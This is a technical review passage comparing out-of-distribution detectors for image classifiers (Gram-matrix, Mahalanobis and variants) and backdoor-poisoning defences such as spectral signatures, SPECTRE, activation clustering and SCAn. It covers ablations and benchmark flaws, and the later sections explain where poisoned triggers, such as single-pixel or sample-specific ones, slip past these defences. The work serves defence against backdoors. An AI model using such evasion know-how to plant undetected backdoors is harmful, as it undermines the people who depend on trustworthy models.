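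Sastry and Oore recommend using the whole matrix because the diagonal sometimes did well where the off-diagonal entries did not, and vice versa. Row sums of the whole matrix take no more storage than the diagonal, since both give one number per channel. But the diagonal is simpler to compute and explain, and on average came within 0.3 points of the full method.

### Weighing the layers

Layer deviations differ in scale for reasons unrelated to how abnormal an image is. A layer with 512 channels has eight times as many row sums as one with 64, so its total deviation tends to be larger. Dividing each layer's deviation by its mean on normal images corrects for this without any OOD examples.

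Removing the division lowered the average for the range test on all entries from 95.7% to 90.4%. About nine tenths of this drop comes from one network, the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100:

| OOD set, for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 | Normalised | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|
| iSUN (scenes) | 95.1 | 65.4 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 97.0 | 62.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 95.1 | 66.6 |
| House numbers | 81.4 | 55.6 |

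Normalisation changed the results for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 by at most half a point. For the DenseNet trained on house numbers, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, the plain sum scored 84.7%, compared with 80.2% with normalisation. Normalisation is therefore best seen as protection against a severe failure on some networks, since it makes little difference on others.

Normalisation mostly made the results worse on near-OOD inputs. The ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 detected 32.8% of CIFAR-100 images with normalised layers and 42.2% with the plain sum. The plain sum also gave higher detection rates in two of the other three tests between these datasets. This may be because the wider, deeper layers dominate a plain sum, and these layers represent objects more than textures. Detection rates were low in all these tests, even without normalisation.

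Reimplementations do not always divide by the layer means. The pytorch-ood documentation for the detector includes this division in the formula, but the code adds the raw deviations and divides the total by 50. Dividing every score by the same constant does not change how the images rank, so this is equivalent to the plain sum in the ablation.

### Single orders and single blocks

To see which orders matter, Sastry and Oore built detectors that each used a single order across all layers. Orders above 1 improved the detection rate in 24 of 28 tests. They helped whether the detector used mean and variance or the range test.

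For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, higher orders lowered the detection rate on both architectures. Sastry and Oore say they would like to understand these exceptions better. The reason may be that photographs of similar kinds of objects produce similar peak activations and so differ mainly in their moderate activations, which a high order largely ignores. Nobody appears to have checked this on these networks.

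Even orders usually did better than odd ones. This fits the earlier point that positive and negative products can cancel at odd orders but not at even ones. Odd orders did better in a few tests, including with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set.

Since the best order varies between datasets, a user without OOD examples cannot know which to choose. Sastry and Oore therefore add up the deviations from all ten, and describe the result as an ensemble effect. But an entry outside its range at order 7 is usually also outside it at orders 8, 9 and 10, so the layer sum counts the same deviation repeatedly. This gives peak activations more weight than the moderate ones that order 1 also measures. The combined score gives higher orders most of the weight even on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where they do worse.

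The single-order tests show that higher orders improve this detector, but they do not show that order 1 lacks the information. Higher orders may partly compensate for the crude range test, which Sastry and Oore describe as a weak approximation to the true probability density. They suggest that a detector with a better density estimate might not need higher orders.

In Sastry and Oore's released code, the functions that record ranges and score images use only order 10 by default. Their experiments pass in orders 1 to 10, so someone using the code should set the orders explicitly.

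A similar test used all ten orders but only one block of layers at a time, out of four in ResNet and three in DenseNet. In every combination of network and OOD dataset, earlier blocks were more informative than later ones. The difference was larger for networks trained on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

Early layers respond to edges, colours and simple textures, so this result suggests that the detector relies heavily on low-level differences between datasets. That would help with house numbers, which look unlike the training photographs at every scale, but less with CIFAR-100 images in a CIFAR-10 network. Another possible explanation is that early feature maps are larger (32 × 32 positions in the released ResNet, compared with 4 × 4 in the last block), so the orders can differ more from each other in early layers. The experiment does not separate these explanations. Either way, a detector that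 uses only the last layers, as many feature-based methods do, leaves out the layers that were most useful here.

### How the ranges fail

An additional training image can widen a range but never narrow it. If the range is 2 to 10 and one corrupted training image has a value of 40, the range becomes 2 to 40. A new value of 13 then has a deviation of 0 instead of 0.3. A value of 50 has a deviation of (50 − 40) / 40 = 0.25 instead of 4, because the outlier also increases the divisor. One unusual image can widen many ranges at once, since it contributes a value to every entry in every layer.

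Poisoned training data cause a more serious version of this problem. If the training set contains images with a backdoor trigger, the network assigns them to the attacker's class, and their activations become part of that class's normal range. The detector may then accept inputs that contain the trigger. Beatrix instead sets the normal range from trusted images, and replaces the minimum and maximum with limits based on the median absolute deviation.

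Even without outliers, ranges depend on how many training images a class has. By the 2/(n + 1) rule, a normal image from a class with 500 training images has about ten times as many entries out of range as one from a class with 5,000. The layer means and the threshold are the same for all classes, so rare classes will tend to produce more than their share of false alarms. The overall rate of 5% does not show this, so it helps to check the rate for each class too.

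Dividing by a limit near zero can make one entry dominate the score. If a channel is almost silent on a class, its diagonal entry might have a maximum of 0.001, and a value of 1 then gives a deviation of 999. If the maximum is exactly zero, the formula is undefined. Sastry and Oore's code adds 0.000001 to the limit before dividing, so a value of 1 gives a deviation of one million. Activity in a normally silent channel is evidence that something is wrong, but the size of this deviation depends mostly on an arbitrary constant.

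A minimum near zero is harmless if entries cannot be negative, because the deviation below the range is then at most 1. But convolution outputs can produce negative entries. With a range of 0.01 to 10, a value of −3 gives a deviation of 301. *A Multi-Scale Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermoscopic Images* (2023), which adapts the method to pictures of skin lesions, rescales the Gram entries to between 0 and 1 before recording their limits. This puts all entries on a common scale, but a limit can still be close to zero.

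The same problem can distort the layer means. If one of 1,000 held-out images has a deviation of one million in some layer, that layer's mean is at least 1,000. A deviation of 6 there then adds at most 0.006 to the score, so the layer has almost no influence. A mean far above the median is a sign of this problem. A layer has too much influence if no held-out image falls outside any of its ranges, because its mean is then zero. The released code adds 0.0000001 to each mean, so a deviation of 0.3 in such a layer adds three million to the score.

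Overflow can make the detector accept an image without any visible error. Suppose an entry at a high order exceeds the largest number the arithmetic can hold, and the program stores it as infinity. If this happens on a training image, the recorded maximum is infinite and no finite value can exceed it. If it then happens on a new image, subtracting infinity from infinity gives "not a number", which carries through to the total score. Comparing "not a number" with the threshold always returns false, so the program doesn't flag the image. Checking the stored ranges and every score for non-finite values prevents this.

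Very small activations have the reverse problem, underflow. At order 10, an activation contributes its 20th power to a diagonal entry, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero for activations below about 0.006. Channels that are weakly active on a class can therefore have a recorded maximum of exactly zero at high orders, which again causes division by a tiny constant.

Storage grows with the number of classes. With row sums, the ResNet from the previous section needs about 4.5 million limits for ten classes, or 18 megabytes at four bytes each, and would need 1.8 gigabytes for a thousand classes. Storing limits for individual entries would take about 3 gigabytes for ten classes and 300 gigabytes for a thousand. The arrays in Sastry and Oore's pseudocode would take more than three times as much, because they reserve as much space for every layer as for the widest one. Sastry and Oore point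 out that row sums also reduce the time to compare an image with its ranges, from quadratic in the number of channels to linear.

### Replacing the extremes with quantiles

DEEL's *Gram method*, a notebook from the OODEEL library of OOD detectors, reports that the min/max version often gives a score of zero because the large training set makes the ranges so wide that all normal validation images and many OOD images fall within them. Computing the ranges from fewer images would reduce the problem, but DEEL objects that more data should improve a detector.

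The 2/(n + 1) rule explains why this affects some networks much more than others. Suppose a small digit classifier gives 100 statistics per image and has 6,000 training images per class. Normal images then have an average of 0.03 statistics outside their ranges, so at least 96% of them score exactly zero. OOD images that also stay within the ranges are indistinguishable from these normal images. In a large network with 227,000 statistics, normal images have dozens outside their ranges on average, so zeros should be much less common.

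DEEL replaces the minimum and maximum with quantiles. For a chosen q, a fraction q of normal images fall below the lower limit, and a fraction q exceed the upper limit. With q = 0.01, each entry is outside its limits on about 2% of normal images, however many images are used to set them. More data make the limits more accurate without steadily widening them, and a single outlier among thousands of images has almost no effect.

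The notebook's formula also differs from the original by dividing deviations in both directions by the lower limit, whereas Sastry and Oore divide an excess by the upper limit. With limits of 2 and 10, a value of 13 has a deviation of 3/2 = 1.5 instead of 3/10 = 0.3. Unusually high values therefore count for more than in the original, and a lower limit near zero can inflate their deviations even when no entry is negative.

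The notebook reports an AUROC of 0.990 for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the OOD set and q = 0.01. The AUROC was only 0.637 for a small network trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 4, with the digits 5 to 9 as the OOD set and q = 0.2. The digits experiment reuses the training images as the normal test images, which should have made it easier than a proper test. But the held-out digits are near-OOD inputs, and the detector used only two layers. The notebook also describes this network as convolutional, but the model in its code is named "toy_mlp", and MLP usually means a fully connected network. If the network is fully connected, each channel has only one position, so higher orders of individual entries would add nothing.

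DEEL reports that quantiles improved on the min/max version in its experiments but does not give results for both, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Quantiles also add a setting, q, whose effect is unknown because the two experiments differ in almost everything else as well. With q = 0.2, as in the digits experiment, 40% of normal values count as deviations, so the score includes much of the ordinary variation that the min/max version excludes. A user can measure the false alarm rate for each q on normal images, but finding the q that detects the most OOD inputs requires OOD examples.

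## How the Mahalanobis and spectral-signature baselines work

Like Gram-matrix detectors, the standard baselines look for unusual internal activations. Most of them turn each image into one feature vector and measure how the features vary together across images, whereas a Gram matrix records which channels are active together at the positions of a single image. The Mahalanobis detector, like the Gram detectors, checks new inputs one at a time, but it does so using covariance across images. Spectral signatures use that covariance to search a training set for poisoned examples.

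### The Mahalanobis detector

The Mahalanobis distance from a point to a mean measures each deviation relative to how much normal data vary in that direction. Suppose two channels have mean 0 and variance 1 on normal images, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) both have a squared Euclidean distance of 8 from the mean. The variance along the diagonal through (2, 2) is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, so the squared Mahalanobis distance of that point is 8/1.9, or about 4.2. The variance along the other diagonal is only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the squared Mahalanobis distance of (2, −2) is 80. Each channel is two standard deviations from its mean at both points, but (2, −2) is more unusual because the channels normally rise and fall together.

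Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, built an OOD detector on this distance:

1. At the end of each block of layers, average every feature map over its positions. This gives a vector f with one number per channel.
2. From the training images, compute a mean vector μ for each class and one covariance matrix Σ of the deviations from the class means, shared by all classes.
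3. For a new image, compute (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) for each class and keep the smallest value.
4. Change every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that reduces this distance, then measure the distance again.
5. Combine the distances from all blocks in a weighted sum, with weights from a logistic regression trained to separate normal from abnormal images.

The classes share one covariance matrix partly out of necessity. The last features of the ResNet that Lee and colleagues used have 512 channels, but CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. A 512 × 512 covariance matrix estimated from 500 images has no inverse, so step 3 would be impossible with a separate matrix for each class.

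Step 3 uses the distance to the nearest class in each block, whatever label the network predicts. The detector can therefore miss a mismatch between features and prediction, which the Gram detectors test for. If a backdoored network labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, but the features in some block are still typical of stop signs, the distance in that block is small, even though the distance to the predicted class would be large.

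Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model by its link with softmax. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with a shared covariance, the probability of each class given the features has exactly the form of a softmax classifier. They infer that a trained softmax network might have such features, but other distributions can lead to the same class probabilities. As further support, they found that assigning each image to its nearest class mean gave about the same accuracy as softmax. This result shows that the classes are well separated, but OOD detection depends more on how the features are distributed far from the means.

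### What the perturbation and the layer weights add

The distance alone accounts for only part of the detector's performance. Lee and colleagues tested each addition on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the OOD set:

| Score | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 32.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance, final features only | 54.5 |
| With pixel perturbation | 92.3 |
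| With all blocks | 91.5 |
| With both | 96.4 |

The perturbation helps if it moves normal images further toward their class mean than it moves OOD images. Lee and colleagues tuned the perturbation's size and the weight of each block on 1,000 images from each pair of normal and OOD datasets, so the detector was tuned on the kind of input it was meant to detect.

They also tuned the settings without OOD images, using normal images altered slightly so that the network misclassified them. For some pairs of network and OOD dataset, this made little difference. With the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, detection of Tiny ImageNet fell from 97.1% to 95.5%. With the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, detection of house numbers fell from 91.9% to 41.9%, and detection of LSUN scenes from 90.9% to 56.6%. Published Mahalanobis scores are therefore hard to interpret unless we know how the settings were chosen.

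### Covariance across images and within one image

Two channels can rise and fall together across images without ever being active in the same place. Suppose each channel's map has two positions. On one normal image, channel a's map is (4, 0) and channel b's is (0, 4). On another, a's is (8, 0) and b's is (0, 8). Both channels average 2 on the first image and 4 on the second, so their averages are perfectly correlated across the two images, even though the Gram entry for a and b is 0 on both.

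Suppose an abnormal image gives both channels the map (4, 0). Both averages are again 2, so a Mahalanobis detector that uses them cannot distinguish this image from the first normal one. The Gram entry, however, is 4 × 4 = 16, far outside the normal range.

The relation between the two kinds of covariance is exact. For a layer with m positions, the average Gram matrix over a class is

average of G / m = μ μᵀ + (covariance of the pooled features across images) + (average covariance across positions within an image)

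For the two normal images above, the entry for a and b is 9 + 1 − 10 = 0. The Mahalanobis detector uses the mean and covariance across images, but averaging each map in step 1 discards the covariance within images, which still affects the Gram entries.

The Mahalanobis detector has an advantage when the relation between channels matters more than their size. If the two channels with correlation 0.9 from the earlier example both have their means moved to 5, the point (2, −2) becomes (7, 3). With one position per channel, the Gram entries at order 1 are 49, 9 and 21. Among 5,000 normal images, each channel would range from roughly 1.3 to 8.7, so all three entries are well within their limits. The range test therefore gives this image a deviation of zero, although its squared Mahalanobis distance is 80. The test misses the image because it limits each product separately and doesn't check whether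 the two channels are almost equal, as they normally are.

The Mahalanobis detector uses a fixed covariance matrix, computed from the training set, to score a feature vector from each test image, whereas a Gram detector computes a new matrix from each test image.

### The relative distance for near-OOD inputs

The Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in every direction of the feature space, including many that have nothing to do with the classes. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) examined this in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, using a network trained on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. They split the squared distance into independent directions, each contributing its squared offset divided by its variance. The OOD images were clearly further away than normal images in the 120 directions with the largest variance, but looked like normal images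 in the rest, which made up much of the total. As with the mean-and-variance version of the Gram score, ordinary variation in many uninformative terms can hide a large deviation in a few.

Ren and colleagues subtract a second distance, measured from a single Gaussian fitted to the whole training set without regard to class:

relative distance to class k = (distance to class k) − (distance to the overall mean)

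In directions where the classes do not differ, the two Gaussians are nearly the same, so their contributions cancel. The table gives AUROCs for a convolutional network trained from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned. Both distances use only the features just before the final layer.

| Network | Normal / OOD | Mahalanobis | Relative | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
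| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 0.749 | 0.810 | 0.801 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.885 | 0.897 | 0.893 |
| Fine-tuned transformer | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 0.944 | 0.931 | 0.923 |
| Fine-tuned transformer | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.995 |

The subtraction fixes a fault in the Wide ResNet, but the corrected distance is less than a point better than the network's confidence. On the fine-tuned transformer, the subtraction makes the distance slightly worse. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the directions that do not separate the classes, which leaves little to subtract.

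The relative distance was also more stable during training. On a benchmark of DNA sequences, the AUROC of the plain distance fell from 0.662 to 0.531 as the network trained for longer, although the network's classification accuracy rose. The AUROC of the relative distance rose along with the accuracy and ended at 0.690.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) again found the plain Mahalanobis distance weak on the near-OOD tests in the OpenOOD benchmark. Adjusting the covariance matrix improved both the plain and the relative distance on those tests.

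### When the features are not Gaussian

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, asked why the Mahalanobis distance works well on some ImageNet networks and badly on others with similar accuracy. In one test, at a 5% false-alarm rate, the distance missed 31.3% of the OOD images with one vision transformer and 58.2% with a more accurate transformer of a different design.

They traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, nearly all vectors of a class have about the same length. The first network's features roughly followed this pattern, but the second's varied much more in length, both within and between classes, which broke the assumption that all classes share one covariance.

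A shared variance can hide outliers of a compact class. If one class has variance 1 in some direction and another class of equal size has variance 9, their shared variance is 5. A point 3 units from the compact class's mean in that direction has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 9 using that class's own variance, but only 9/5 = 1.8 using the shared variance.

In the second network, images with short feature vectors got low distances whether they were normal or OOD. This helps explain why the Mahalanobis detector often accepts plain black or single-colour images, which cause little activity in the network and so have short feature vectors.

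Müller and Hein divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distance. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). Normalizing requires no OOD images, and it reduced the detector's error on most of the 44 ImageNet networks they tested. For the second network, it also reduced the class variances' average deviation from the shared variance, from 0.26 to 0.12. However, the detector can no longer use overall activation strength, which Gram entries retain.

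Müller and Hein also note that later work computes the distance only from the features just before the class scores. A recent "Mahalanobis" result may therefore come from a simpler detector than the one by Lee and colleagues, without the early layers that Sastry and Oore found most informative for Gram matrices.

### Channel means and standard deviations

Quintanilha and colleagues (2019) describe each image by the mean and standard deviation of its channels, and train a logistic regression on these statistics to recognise OOD inputs. Sastry and Oore report that this method performs about as well as Lee and colleagues' detector without perturbing the pixels. It therefore also suits inputs such as text, which cannot change by small continuous amounts. But like Lee and colleagues' detector, it learns from OOD examples, and Sastry and Oore point out that it needs a new regression for each combination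 of network, training set and OOD set.

This is the baseline closest to a Gram matrix. The mean and standard deviation of a feature map over its positions determine the channel's diagonal entry at order 1, which is the number of positions times the sum of their squares. The two numbers contain more information than the entry, since a channel with mean 3 and standard deviation 4 has the same entry as one with mean 4 and standard deviation 3 (the squares add up to 25 in both cases). The Gram matrix adds products of different channels and, at higher orders, more weight on peaks. Comparing the two detectors does not isolate the value of those additions, because only one of them learns from OOD examples.

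*A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection* (Haroush et al.) also uses low-order statistics from the whole network, but does not use OOD examples. Its detector gives each input a p-value, the probability that a normal input would look at least as abnormal. Flagging inputs with a p-value below 0.05 limits false alarms to 5% of normal inputs.

### Spectral signatures

Suppose an attacker has added a trigger to 250 pictures of planes and labelled them "bird". The training images labelled "bird" then contain a large clean group and a small poisoned one. If the features of the two groups have sufficiently different means, the gap between them stretches the class in one direction. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this direction to find the poisoned images:

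1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, take the feature vectors of its images from a late layer and subtract their mean.
3. Find the direction in which the centred vectors vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that has these vectors as its rows.
4. Score each image by the square of its projection onto that direction.
5. Remove the highest scorers, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images thought possible.
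6. Train a new network on what remains.

Tran and colleagues prove a condition under which this separates the groups. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, Δ the difference between the two means, and σ² an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The method works if

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of Δ. The condition guarantees a threshold on the projection that fewer than a share ε of the clean images exceed, and that all but a share ε of the poisoned ones do.

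This is because mixing the groups adds variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along the line between their means. When the condition holds, this added variance is at least 6(1 − ε)σ², while neither group has variance above σ² in any direction, so the direction of greatest variance must lie partly along Δ. The proof does not assume Gaussian features.

For the guarantee to hold, the means must be about 11σ apart when 5% of the class is poisoned, and about 24σ apart when 1% is. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can also succeed with smaller gaps.

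In experiments on CIFAR-10, poisoning increased the spread of a class's features, mainly in one direction. When poisoned car images were added to the cat class, the largest singular value rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second rose only from 892 to 1,031. The same method failed on raw pixels because the images vary too much. Training amplifies the trigger in the network's features because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label.

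The method worked on many of the later layers, but Tran and colleagues report results for the layer where it removed the most poisoned images on average. This gives the published results an advantage, because a defender who doesn't know which images are poisoned can't choose a layer this way.

The method also removes clean images. A defender who does not know which label the attacker chose must apply it to every class. If the defender allows for 250 poisoned images, the method removes 375 images from each of the ten classes. Even if these include all 250 poisoned images, the other 3,500 are clean, or 7% of the training set.

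Spectral signatures need a batch that contains poisoned images, so they cannot replace a run-time detector. A single image has no direction of greatest variance, and in a batch of clean images that direction reflects ordinary variation. But a defender who has found the direction in a poisoned training set could save it and project new inputs onto it.

The method is still used outside image recognition. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code, where every attack tested had a 100% success rate, even with only 1% of the data poisoned.

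### Robust whitening in SPECTRE

Spectral signatures fail when features in a class vary more in some other direction than in the one that separates poisoned from clean images. Suppose clean features have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and poisoning shifts 5% of the images by 8 in the second direction. The shift raises the variance in the second direction from 1 to about 4 (1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 64), still far below the 100 in the first. The top singular vector therefore follows the first direction, where poisoned and clean images look the same.

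*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) rescales the features so that the clean images have variance 1 in every direction, a step called whitening. In the example, the poisoned direction then has variance 4 and the other has variance 1, so the top singular vector aligns with the poisoned direction. Whitening with the covariance of all the images would not work, because it would also shrink the poisoned direction to variance 1. SPECTRE therefore estimates the clean mean and covariance with a robust method that limits the influence of a small corrupted share of the data. Its guarantee assumes that the clean features are Gaussian.

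Robust estimation needs many more samples than a class provides. Hayase and colleagues had 5,000 images per class and 4,096 features, so they first project the features onto a smaller number of leading directions. Keeping too few directions may leave out the one that contains the poison signal, while keeping too many makes the covariance estimate unreliable. Even a moderate 60 directions failed completely in one of their tests, so SPECTRE includes a procedure for choosing the number.

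After whitening with robust estimates of the mean and covariance, an image's squared distance from the mean is its squared Mahalanobis distance. This distance weights all whitened directions equally, whereas the original spectral score uses only the direction of greatest variance. SPECTRE's score is a compromise that gives more weight to directions with more variance left after whitening.

The compromise mattered most when the attacker spread the signature over several directions. Hayase and colleagues tested a two-pixel trigger, with each pixel appearing in half of the poisoned training images. Of 250 poisoned images, 69 remained after removal by Mahalanobis distance, 97 after removal by the top direction of the whitened features, and 30 after removal by the compromise.

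With a single-pixel trigger, the original method failed at 64 to 256 poisoned images, which were already enough for the attack to work. The defence removed clean images instead of poisoned ones, and the retrained network was more vulnerable to the trigger than one with no defence. SPECTRE removed the backdoor across the whole range Hayase and colleagues tested.

### Splitting a class into two groups

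Activation clustering also looks for two groups within a class, but it assigns every image to one of them instead of scoring outliers. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho et al., 2018) reduces the activations of the last hidden layer to a few dimensions, then uses the k-means algorithm to divide them into two compact clusters. The method needs no trusted data.

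K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so Chen and colleagues propose three ways to decide whether one is poisoned:

- **Relative size.** Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, while a poisoned class split into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one. If an attacker can have poisoned at most 10% of a class, a cluster below that size is suspect.
- **Fit.** The silhouette score measures how well two clusters describe the data. A value above about 0.10 to 0.15 suggested poisoning in their experiments.
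- **Reclassification.** Train a new network without the cluster and use it to label the removed images. If it labels 300 of the "speed limit" images as stop signs and only 40 as speed limits, the cluster is probably poisoned.

K-means almost always separated poisoned from clean examples in tests on digits, traffic signs and film reviews with fixed triggers. Poisoned examples with subtler triggers are harder to separate. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the features of clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 images do not separate well when the trigger is a single pixel.

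SCAn, the detector from *Demon in the Variant*, tests whether two Gaussian groups describe a class better than one. It assumes that clean and triggered images have different mean features but the same covariance. Ma and colleagues show that the test amounts to a Mahalanobis distance between the two groups, weighted by the share of triggered images. If n images include a share r with triggers, and d² is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the group means, two groups improve the fit (twice the log-likelihood) by

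n × r × (1 − r) × d²

This explains why SCAn needs dozens of triggered images. Suppose a class has 1,000 images and d² is 100. The improvement is 4,750 with 50 triggered images, but only about 500 with 5. Cutting a clean Gaussian class in half gives an improvement of about 640, so the 5 triggered images do not stand out, even though each one differs clearly from the clean images.

Ma and colleagues also question the Gaussian assumption behind SCAn and SPECTRE. In a network with a sample-specific backdoor, they found that about 60% of the features failed a standard normality test. That rules out an exact Gaussian model, but it doesn't show how much detection suffers, because such tests reject even small departures from normality when the sample is large. The assumption that clean and poisoned features have different means is probably the greater weakness. Sample-specific triggers shrink this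 difference, and SCAn, activation clustering and the separation condition for spectral signatures all depend on it.

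## Out-of-distribution detection results on image benchmarks

In Sastry and Oore's own tests, the Gram detector matched or beat the best competing method on most image datasets, without using any OOD examples. In later benchmarks, it usually did worse than the network's own softmax confidence. The choice of test images explains part of the difference, and the networks or the code probably explain the rest.

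### The 2020 comparison

Sastry and Oore compared their Gram detector with others on the 24 pairings of network and OOD dataset from their ablation, using networks that Lee and colleagues had released. By their count, based on the detection rate at 5% false alarms, the Gram detector was best in 15 pairings, tied for best in 6 and second in 3. Its main competitor, the Mahalanobis detector, had the advantage of settings tuned on samples from each OOD dataset.

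In the six "level" pairings, the Mahalanobis detector was actually ahead by 0.3 to 0.8 points, but both detectors scored above 99%. The table shows detection rates for the ResNets on the pairings where the two detectors differ most, along with the near-OOD tests that the 24 pairings leave out:

| Training set | OOD set | Confidence | Mahalanobis | Gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 50.5 | 87.8 | 97.6 |
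| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 20.3 | 91.9 | 80.8 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 78.3 | 98.4 | 85.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 33.3 | 41.6 | 32.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 19.1 | 20.2 | 12.2 |

On CIFAR-100 against house numbers, the Gram detector did worse than Lee and colleagues' detector when theirs was tuned with OOD images. When they tuned it without OOD images, it caught only 41.9% of the house numbers on this network, about half of what the Gram detector caught.

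The Gram detector failed more clearly on networks trained on house numbers. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, it trailed the Mahalanobis detector by 13 points on the ResNet and 16 on the DenseNet. On the ResNet, it caught only 7.5 points more than a detector using confidence alone.

On near-OOD inputs, the Gram detector did worse than confidence in all four tests, two for each architecture. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the Gram detector identified 26.7% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 40.3% for confidence and 14.5% for the tuned Mahalanobis detector. Neither the Gram nor the Mahalanobis detector reliably detected near-OOD inputs.

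Sastry and Oore used only one trained network for each architecture and training set, so their averages don't show how much the detection rate would vary between training runs.

### Photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels

Eighteen of the 24 pairings use photographs from Tiny ImageNet, LSUN or iSUN, shrunk to the size of CIFAR images. The shrunken sets come from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), which introduced ODIN, a detector that rescales the class scores and perturbs the pixels before measuring confidence. The Gram detector won all 12 of these pairings that involved a CIFAR network and tied the other 6. It won three of the six pairings without shrunken photographs and lost the other three.

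*CSI* (Tack et al., 2020) found that the resized LSUN and ImageNet sets are easy to detect because faulty image operations left artificial noise in them. A score that measures only an image's smoothness detected these sets surprisingly well.

Nearest-neighbour resizing produces noise of this kind. When a photograph 256 pixels wide is reduced to 32, each new pixel replaces a block of 8 × 8 = 64 pixels. Averaging the block would reduce independent pixel noise by a factor of √64 = 8. Nearest-neighbour resizing instead keeps one pixel from the block, so all of the noise remains and thin lines break up into dots. Neighbouring pixels then differ abruptly, which produces strong responses from filters in a network's early layers, the layers that Sastry and Oore found most useful for the Gram detector.

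The results on Tiny ImageNet are further evidence that the detector was reacting to the source of the images. *OpenOOD* removed 1,207 of the dataset's 10,000 test images because they belong to CIFAR-10 classes. Sastry and Oore used a full set of 10,000, and their detector flagged 98.7% of them on the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. If about 12% of their images also belonged to CIFAR-10 classes, the detector must have flagged at least 89% of those, compared with 5% of the images from CIFAR-10. The benchmark counted these detections as successes, although they are false alarms by the usual definition.

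Liang and colleagues also made cropped versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, by cutting a small patch out of each photograph instead of shrinking it. Sastry and Oore report results on these in an appendix. The table gives the mean detection rate over the four CIFAR networks:

| OOD set | Confidence | Mahalanobis | Gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, shrunk | 38.2 | 94.6 | 98.2 |
| LSUN, cropped | 36.9 | 59.1 | 77.1 |
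| Tiny ImageNet, shrunk | 34.5 | 92.4 | 97.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 38.0 | 79.3 | 92.7 |

The largest drops were on networks trained on CIFAR-100. On the ResNet, the Gram detector fell from 96.6% on shrunken LSUN images to 64.8% on cropped ones, and the Mahalanobis detector fell from 90.9% to 64.8%.

Confidence does about equally well on both versions, while the two detectors that use internal activations do much worse on the cropped one. We would expect this if resizing noise makes internal activations abnormal but has little effect on the final prediction. If so, the noise inflates the Gram detector's advantage over confidence.

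It does not explain the Gram detector's advantage over the Mahalanobis detector, which is larger on cropped images. On LSUN, the Gram detector leads by 4 points on shrunken images and 18 on cropped ones. Most of the increase comes from the DenseNets, where the Mahalanobis detector caught only 48.2% and 42.1% of cropped LSUN images. On the ResNets, the average lead was similar for both versions (3 and 4 points).

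Cropping also changes what the picture shows, since a small patch of a large photograph may contain only wall or sky. A better test keeps the photographs the same and changes only the resizing method. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) ran this test with LSUN as the OOD set for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Existing detectors had unusually low error rates with nearest-neighbour resizing, the method closest to the original benchmark. Tack and colleagues built corrected versions of the two sets with a sound resizing method, and these would be the natural choice for retesting a Gram detector.

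The flawed sets remained in use for years. Tajwar et al. (2021) argued in *No True State-of-the-Art?* that OOD detectors perform inconsistently across datasets, and used the resized LSUN images in their experiments. Zhang and colleagues excluded both resized sets from version 1.5 of their benchmark because the artefacts make detection trivial, and noted that the pytorch-ood library still included them in 2023.

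### The OpenOOD benchmarks

The first version of *OpenOOD* ran 35 methods with common network architectures and training settings. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the Gram detector had an AUROC of 0.586 on near-OOD images and 0.675 on far-OOD images. The corresponding AUROCs were 0.869 and 0.896 for confidence, and 0.665 and 0.888 for the Mahalanobis detector.

The Gram detector beat confidence in only two of the eight OOD comparisons, both with far-OOD images, which look very different from the training data. For a network trained on handwritten digits, with textures, objects and scenes as the OOD images, the Gram detector scored 0.998 and confidence scored 0.985. For a network trained on ImageNet, with textures, digits and house numbers as the OOD images, the Gram detector scored 0.892 and confidence scored 0.862.

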